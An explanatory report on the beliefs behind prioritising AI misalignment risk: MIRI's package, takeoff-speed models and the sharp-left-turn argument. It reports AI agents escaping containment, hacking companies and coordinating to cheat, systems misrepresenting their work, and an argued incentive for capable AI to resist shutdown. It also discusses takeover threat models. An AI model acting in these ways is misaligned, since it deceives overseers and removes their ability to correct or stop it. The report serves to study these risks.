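# The Beliefs Behind Putting AI Misalignment First, and Which of Them the Priority Needs

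## What it means to put misalignment first

Misalignment-first is the view that work on the risks of advanced AI should first aim to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers and users did not intend. Stopping people from using AI to do harm or seize power comes after that. People who hold this view usually also hold five beliefs about how AI will develop and how the world will respond, which this report calls "the package". Some go well beyond ranking problems and conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, would almost certainly bring catastrophe if anyone built it soon, and that only a worldwide halt to its development would be enough.

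Putting misalignment first involves several views, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

### Three risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) began breaking loose inside the company in May. They soon got onto the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. Large groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The case counts as misalignment because no human attacker was behind the break-ins. This account is partisan, since Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares is its president,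 and the two are the best-known defenders of the package of beliefs behind putting misalignment first.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. The AI may do just what its user asks. The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026) recounts a report by Anthropic that a Chinese state-linked hacking group had used the company's model, Claude, to spy on roughly 30 targets, including banks, chemical makers and government agencies, and that 80 to 90 percent of the operation was automated. This spying was far less harmful than an engineered pandemic would be, but both are cases of people using AI to carry out their own harmful aims.

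In power concentration, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a country or the world. The usual examples are hypothetical, such as a president who fills the armed forces with AI systems loyal to him personally and then cancels an election. Past rulers who tried to seize such control needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refused. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the general mechanism. Automation lowers the value of human labour, and a few people with a huge AI workforce could then seize power over existing institutions or grow so rich that the institutions stop mattering.

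These three do not cover everything that could go wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, also lists mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes are cases where neither a person nor an AI is working against the developers, and structural risks are a large leftover category in which each risk often needs its own remedy. Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes.

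Putting misalignment first is a real choice because reducing that risk may increase others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that reliably does what people want is also a better tool for people who want something terrible. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they allow that other techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff.

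### How a model comes by its goals

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, an algorithm runs through trillions of words, has the model predict each next fragment of text, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes this process, which takes months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores may come from a person, another model, or an automatic check such as a set of tests for a piece of code. When they come from people's ratings, directly or through a model that predicts those ratings, the method is called reinforcement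 learning from human feedback.

Engineers choose the data and the scoring rule, and the algorithm finds weights that do well by that rule. Nobody writes a goal into the model directly. Whatever determines the model's behavior lies somewhere in billions of numbers, which nobody can read line by line the way a programmer reads ordinary software. Two models could give identical answers all through training, one because it is disposed to help people and the other because it is disposed to get high scores, and their scores alone would not distinguish them. Researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which is choosing a training target that captures what the developers want, and inner alignment, which is getting the system to adopt that target.

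In this literature, an AI system has a goal if it keeps steering toward some outcome when circumstances change. The word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. MIRI's usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that is said to have the goal of winning because it defends its pieces, sets traps and adjusts when an opponent blocks its plans, all in ways that help it win.

### Three conclusions

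The modest conclusion, the priority claim, is that the next unit of effort on AI risk does most good when spent on misalignment. This is a comparison at the margin, so it depends on how likely and how bad each danger is, and also on tractability, which is how much of a problem one more unit of effort removes. Another year of work can reduce a problem considerably even if the problem is very hard to solve completely. The claim doesn't require a minimum probability of doom. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% can accept it, as long as another year of work on misalignment would do more good than the same year spent on misuse or power concentration. Effort includes non-technical work, such as a diplomat negotiating limits on AI systems that nobody could control.

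The near-certainty claim is about one probability. If anyone builds superintelligence soon with current methods, it runs, catastrophe is close to certain, where catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bensinger, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introductory essay, report that the institute's research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Yudkowsky has gone higher. Kraus recalls him telling a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. In Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) the bar for success is correspondingly low. He would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting below certainty that everyone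 dies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.)

The last claim, the halt claim, is that the only adequate response is to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. *The Problem* calls for an effective global ban and says that regulation by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough. As a first step it proposes an "off switch", meaning the machinery for a shutdown. Governments would identify the relevant developers, track the hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who gives the order. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much the same in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty they propose would put most of the world's high-performance AI chips under monitoring and end any research that could lead to superintelligence.

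Each of these claims requires more than the one before. The priority claim requires only a ranking of risks. The near-certainty claim requires a probability close to 1, which a ranking can't establish because the worst of several risks may still be small. The halt claim also requires concluding that nothing short of a halt (more alignment research, tighter security, a slower schedule, a careful company in the lead) would reduce the danger enough.

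This order ranks the claims by how much each demands, but they don't strictly follow from one another. A person could be nearly certain of catastrophe and think further work on misalignment hopeless, in which case more effort might do more good on something else. Near-certainty also leaves the remedy open. In 2022 Yudkowsky did not think humanity could simply decide against building AGI. He wrote that if every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He said success would require a "pivotal use", in which an AI that its makers had managed to align would carry out some task large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous system. He did not think anyone was on course to achieve this, and by 2025 he was asking for a treaty.

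A person can also accept only the priority claim, and Paul Christiano seems to be an example. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His career in alignment is decent evidence that he accepts the priority claim, though it is not the same as his stating it. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases his view as a 50% chance of disaster if the labs move as fast as they can. These estimates are alarming, but well below 90%.

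Christiano also asks for something narrower than a halt. He wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view.

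Figures like these need some care because they are often estimates of different things. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports two more. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, puts the chance that misalignment kills or enslaves ordinary people or otherwise upends their lives within a year at "maybe 20%". Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both estimates already allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in the period, whereas the near-certainty claim assumes that somebody does.

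The gap can be large. Take someone who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, gives takeover a one-in-ten chance, and thinks that only a superintelligence could take over. Then

P(takeover given superintelligence) = 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.30.

These are nearly Christiano's numbers, except that he assumes no slowdown for his one in three but not for his 10%, so his conditional figure should be higher. A 10% forecast alone therefore doesn't show that the forecaster rejects near-certainty. It first has to be converted into a conditional probability.

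### The five beliefs

Together, *The Problem* and *AGI Ruin* (a long numbered list of reasons to expect the worst) contain all the beliefs behind putting misalignment first. The beliefs below are stated in their holders' terms.

1. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, will be fast or discontinuous. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems will speed up the work of improving AI, and Yudkowsky expects fast gains that break many safety assumptions at once.

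2. Capabilities will generalize sharply and alignment will not. "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", as Yudkowsky puts it; Soares's name for the point at which this happens is the sharp left turn.

3. Current alignment methods will not be enough. Training shapes outward behaviour, and the field has no method for putting a chosen goal inside a system or verifying that it is there, so prosaic alignment (extending today's machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence) will fail on a superintelligence.

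4. There will be one decisive deployment. Yudkowsky calls it the first critical try: the first time a system is capable enough that, if it is unaligned, everyone dies and nobody gets to learn from the mistake.

5. Institutions will not respond in time. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and Bensinger and colleagues doubt that even clear evidence of danger would produce the political will for an international halt.

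MIRI holds the last of these as a forecast of what happens by default, which is compatible with campaigning to ban superintelligence. *The Problem* also maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe, and it was written to bring about such a response.

### Where the package came from

Its oldest component dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would keep finding further improvements and would soon far outstrip human beings. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's "intelligence explosion" and describe their institute, later renamed MIRI, as existing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from one. Burden and colleagues (2023), who trace the history of the field, judge that most thinking on human-level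 AI and its alignment before about 2000 was extremely speculative.

Much of this set of beliefs was in place by 2008. Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared that year in an Oxford University Press collection on global catastrophic risks. It distinguishes philosophical failure, where the builders aim at the wrong thing, from technical failure, where the system does not do what they expected. His example of technical failure is a proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then hard-wire the result as their deepest motive. The distinction is a forerunner of the one between outer and inner alignment. Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson also held a long online debate about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. Hanson was sceptical, and people still argue about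 takeoff along similar lines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited the 2008 collection, and his *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider readership. It also popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to overcome all opposition. The tone at MIRI then darkened. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", and *AGI Ruin* followed that year. *The Problem* and the Yudkowsky and Soares book came out in 2025. The book's thesis is its title, on the condition that the builders use something like current techniques and understanding.

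MIRI remains the package's main defender. Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's first anniversary in September 2026 by giving away a thousand copies. In October Soares was still warning that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, and said he had not contributed to his retirement account for ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026).

Similar alarm now comes from inside the AI companies. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is compatible with the priority claim and with any probability from slight to overwhelming. A person can believe this without accepting the package, and some of the package's critics also put misalignment first.

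Surveys give some idea of how many researchers hold each belief, but they don't show which conclusions depend on it. If takeoff turns out to be slow, today's alignment methods work better than MIRI expects, or governments act in time, that might undermine some conclusions but not others. Which of the five beliefs does each of the priority, near-certainty and halt claims depend on?

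## Fast or discontinuous takeoff

"Fast takeoff" refers to three separate claims. The claim about speed is that only months or a few years will separate roughly human-level AI from superintelligence. The claim about continuity is that AI progress will at some point jump far above its earlier trend. The claim about locality is that a single project will go through the change alone, while its rivals and the rest of the economy stay roughly where they were.

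A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. If AI became ten times more capable every year on a steady curve, takeoff would be short without a jump. A jump could also happen without a short takeoff, for example if a new training method put one company two years ahead of the trend and progress then returned to its usual pace. And a short takeoff need not be local, because AI companies hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and buy similar chips.

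### From the seed AI to the four-year doubling

In the older picture, all three claims are true at once. A small team writes a "seed AI", a program just good enough at programming to improve its own code. This sets off the intelligence explosion Good described, and within days the program has surpassed every human and every rival, while the economy looks much as it did a month earlier. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky did not commit to that schedule. He mainly wanted safety plans to work even in the fastest plausible case. Many readers still took the seed AI for a forecast, and some of them found it absurd.

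The labels "fast" and "slow" don't help much, because writers define them differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that keeps a wiki on such questions, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count months as fast and years as slow. A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate to Bostrom and slow to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, though most people outside the field would consider it very fast. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to when it could readily automate 100%.

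Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows at about 3%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense because he thought very powerful AI would arrive years before incredibly powerful AI and would make the world much richer in the meantime.

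A takeoff that is slow by this test can still feel abrupt. The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do whatever people do, so the two outputs add up, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output is 1.2, 3.7, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But people living through it would see an ordinary year of 2% growth and, four years later, AI producing three-quarters of all output.

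The test also fails to separate how AI improves from how quickly businesses adopt it. If AI goes from writing all of a company's code to superintelligence in two years, the systems in between may not have time to double world output, and takeoff would then count as fast even if technical progress was smooth. Yudkowsky's view fits the test even less well. He has said he mainly expects growth of around 5% a year until everybody dies, in which case output never doubles within a year.

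In an older interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking one month. Christiano reasoned that the price of getting an AI system to do a given task halves in about a year. This hardly matters while the task is driving a car, but once AI systems can replace researchers, halving the price is more like doubling the number of researchers.

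In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that AI could transform the world quickly. He thought the world would probably become unrecognisable within years of feeling a large impact from AI, with a real chance that it would take only months. But he didn't think "smart enough to improve itself" marked a special threshold, because AI that improves AI will do research and development much as people do and will get gradually better at it. He also argued that training makes hidden leaps less likely, because developers keep selecting for systems that do impressive things. Before any system can design molecular machines, he expected, another will have publicly done something slightly less impressive. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about takeoff speeds too, but found the hard thresholds much less plausible.

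Continuity is therefore the bigger disagreement. Yudkowsky bases his case for a sharp gain partly on an analogy with primate evolution, which Christiano thinks he applies badly. Some claims about generalisation rest on the same analogy, so it is better to judge them together with his case. There is a separate mathematical literature on takeoff speed.

### Why a smooth process can be fast

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set it out for AI; their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Let A be the level of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

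dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, who may duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already found some of the easy ones, such as deleting duplicated text from training data.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting gives

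growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Better software thus enlarges the workforce but also leaves it with harder problems. The ratio r = λ/β shows which effect is stronger. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Take β = 1 and a first doubling of six months. Each doubling then lasts 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

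| r | Change from one doubling to the next | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | none | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. This takes under three years at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 1, where progress doesn't accelerate. None of the three curves has a jump, and they are hard to tell apart early, since the first two doublings together take about 11, 12 and 13 months. An observer who waits for visible acceleration before believing in a short takeoff might not believe in it until much of it is over.

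Progress could be quick even without this feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI workers the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the amount of hardware grows 2.5-fold and the computation each worker needs falls tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If those trends continue until AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort will suddenly be growing many times faster than before, even though neither trend has changed.

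In the simplest version of the model, a thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, not a thousandfold rise in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason for more caution. It models efficiency and capability separately and finds that the weaker of the two sets the pace. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, so a high r for efficiency alone wouldn't be enough.

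The model also starts at full automation and leaves out the transition to it, which could include something close to a jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 to do a day of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and the last task that needed a human were automated suddenly, a company's research staff could quickly grow a thousandfold or more. If tasks were automated one by one over several years, the same growth would be gradual.

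### What anyone knows about r

The best-known estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, who work with the research group Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues report that its central values for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress would fizzle out.

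Chan and colleagues work out what would follow if the averages (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) were correct. Each doubling would last 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. This result is sensitive to the inputs. With r = 1.2, β = 1 and a first doubling of six months, as in the table, the same speed-up would take about 42 months.

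The inputs to these estimates are open to doubt. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published in a field, so the result can change depending on how broadly the field is defined. The data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some of the gains credited to ideas may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. Most estimates also leave out the large improvements made after pretraining, which could make r too low. The estimates track the cost of training a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on data "shakier than most people realize" and want experiments instead.

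Google DeepMind came to a similar view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, judging the evidence on r inconclusive and explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for. It also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. That seems fair, because the evidence on r leans above 1 but a true value of 0.9 would not be surprising.

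### Chips and waiting time

AI research needs chips to run experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. If a developer's AI workforce multiplies while its supply of chips stays fixed, the extra researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu argue that the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. An intelligence explosion from software alone looks possible if σ is above 1. If it is below 1, the chips limit the useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a fixed human workforce would also produce an explosion, and decades of human research have not produced one.

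It is unclear which side of 1 is right. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether this is necessary. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and a large AI workforce might get better at this.

The cap on the speed of software progress can also be very high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies economists' standard formula, in which a parameter ρ below zero means that progress needs both labour and computing power. With ρ = −0.2 (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. If labour and chips carry equal weight, the ceiling is (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^5 = 32. At that rate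 a year of progress would take less than two weeks. With ρ = −1 the ceiling is only 2, too low for a fast takeoff. Epoch AI's researchers say they know of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so the bottleneck argument can't settle whether takeoff will be fast.

Time is a separate constraint. When r is above 1, A becomes infinite in the equation by a definite date (month 46 in the example with r = 1.2). Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback loop as continuous. Real loops have a generation time, which is how long it takes one system to build its successor and the successor to start work. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any date, so A stays finite however much each generation gains. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, and Ord thinks this is the default for such a process.

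Large training runs can now take three months or more. In the example with r = 1.2, the sixth doubling already lasts exactly three months and the later ones are shorter. From then on, the gains would have to arrive as several doublings in each new model, unless developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. So long training runs slow the process down and make it lumpier. Ord worries about the lumps, because larger steps between releases would leave society less chance to learn from AI systems of intermediate power. (Whether small steps would really remove the first critical try is a further dispute.)

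### How speed can make takeoff local

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month gap would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. Ord argues more generally that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

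On this account locality requires only speed and a follower that can't catch up, not a seed AI or a secret insight. Theft, open publication or a government that shares the technology would undo it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the opposite in a slow takeoff, where competitors have time to release alternatives and safety researchers have time to study the systems they actually face. They guess that public alarm could then increase the total work on safety hundreds of times over, so they conclude that safety researchers today should concentrate on the fast case, where fewer others will help.

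### What happened in 2026

AI systems now do much of the labour in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These figures measure AI's share of the work and don't show whether the work gets done faster, because a company can automate nearly all its coding and still have to wait for chips.

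Google similarly reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas. Chan and colleagues note that the best systems now finish pieces of AI research that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks that took a few seconds. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continued, AI could carry out projects that take humans several months by mid-2028. This extrapolation is tentative, and AI that succeeds on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive.

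AI could contribute a lot to AI research without speeding up progress. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to stay on its old trend line, and AI labour could be supplying that extra effort. The leading companies increasingly talk about having AI design and build its own successor, which, Ord writes, they hope and fear could radically speed up progress. Their plans don't show how fast progress is now.

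There is less evidence on invention, which matters more for the growth model because the model depends on AI systems being able to find new research ideas. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where review can be less strict than at the main conference. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts had. But today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. However, the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which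 research directions would succeed, on tasks with checkable answers.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding alone vary widely. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lists a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average of 4 times, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates 2 times. He assumes that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at around 20 times. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All of this extrapolates from people's impressions of their own productivity, which are known to be unreliable.

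Overall, Chan and colleagues think the gains have not yet reached the level at which AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, but are probably approaching it. The 2026 evidence fits this view, though it is much stronger on how much of the coding AI does than on how well AI can invent.

### Where the forecasts stand

Few detailed forecasts predict a takeoff as abrupt as the seed AI scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to a superintelligence. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The simulations alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

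The model behind those odds gives special weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median run, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, so there would be no explosion. Doublings get faster in only 38% of runs. Lifland still thinks superintelligence will more likely than not arrive within three years of automated coding, because hardware keeps growing and the rest of the economy contributes too.

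The model in the project's August update now accounts for the time it takes to train each new system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. New evidence on research taste had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to assume faster improvement there. The update also clarifies that the forecasts assume everyone moves as fast as the technology allows, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

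In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that once AI does the research, there is about a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be an upheaval, but a much slower one than a program rewriting itself over a weekend.

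Christiano seems to have moved too. A commenter in a 2026 LessWrong thread reported a recent conversation in which he put the chance of a slow takeoff, by his own four-year test, at 40%. In an older exchange he had given a slower takeoff 70%. The new figure is second-hand, and it doesn't mean that he now expects a seed AI. A takeoff fails his test whenever AI outruns the economy, and by November he thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If it came that soon, world output, growing at 3%, would have no time to complete a four-year doubling first. He can expect a takeoff that is fast by his own test and still reject the hard thresholds he argued against in 2022.

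## Sharp generalization of capabilities, and whether alignment keeps up

Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump in AI progress relies on primate evolution, and so does the argument for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. The danger requires both conditions. If good behaviour generalizes along with abilities, developers get a very useful system. If neither generalizes, the system is clumsy outside its training and can't do much harm there.

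### Soares's argument

In his 2022 essay on the idea, Soares imagines a team whose AI masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without explicit training in its most skilled feats. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Skills in different domains rest on the same general reasoning. Many kinds of training task teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, and those lessons also work in domains that the training never touched. Natural selection never favoured the best rocket engineers, and humans reached the Moon anyway.

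2. Reality corrects false beliefs. A model with a wrong picture of the world makes wrong predictions, its score drops, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is that "reality hits back".

3. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. Systems with different goals can earn the same training scores, so the scores don't favour the intended goal. Soares compares general capability to a well that many different systems slide into. What a system in the well is trying to achieve is a free parameter, and no similar well pulls it toward human preferences.

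4. Better reasoning wears away the safeguards. Suppose developers have trained an AI to let them switch it off. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so once it reasons well enough to notice this, it has an incentive to drop the trained habit.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI to follow instructions in video games, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The training works, so they conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply. What it learned about avoiding wishful thinking carries over to the new situation, but its training to accept shutdown does not.

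A more recent essay written at Goodfire AI, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, compares two training mistakes. In one, flawed data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When the model later uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can find the error. In the other, flawed data teach a model to seem nice and to want people to become psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't cause any code to fail, and whether the model wants to get rid of it depends on its existing values.

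The same essay argues that even a badly designed training task usually makes a model somewhat smarter, but that instilling human values requires a precise target. If graders reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a flattering model will outscore a sincere one even during training.

This difference between beliefs and goals is real but not absolute, because developers also correct a model's goals by retraining it when they catch it misbehaving. The argument therefore needs a situation in which people can no longer see or judge what the AI is doing, or can no longer correct it.

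Soares thinks the technical problem of alignment is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields, rather than extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the part he considers central. He also said in advance that he would not count an AI's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. He admitted that most of the warning signs he expected had already appeared, so people who were sceptical then would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. This makes his view hard to test on current models. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he could not say which thresholds.

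### What human evolution can show

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. Soares draws lessons about both capabilities and goals from human evolution. After humans arrived, measures such as how fast and how high an animal can travel and how much cargo it can carry began to rise much faster. But humans never came to care about fitness itself. They liked food and sex, which used to promote it, and when they became clever enough to understand fitness, they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

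Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that the human leap came from cultural transmission, a cause that AI training lacks. Brains learn much faster than genomes evolve. At two updates a second, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In other animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Human culture passes some of it on, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. So the leap didn't require brains to suddenly improve, because culture preserved learning that had previously been lost.

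AI developers leave no such resource unused, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model on text that contains much of what earlier generations learned. Pope also denies that condoms are an example of goals failing outside training. Each person learns values from their own life, so ancient and modern humans are more like two models trained on different data than one model moved to a new setting.

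Pope is convincing on the first point. If culture explains the sharp rise in human capabilities, that rise is poor evidence that AI capabilities will jump in a similar way. He allows that a jump could still come from AI systems that do AI research or that gather their own training data. But he expects alignment methods to keep working fairly well through those jumps, because the methods in use in 2023 seemed compatible with that period's advances in capability.

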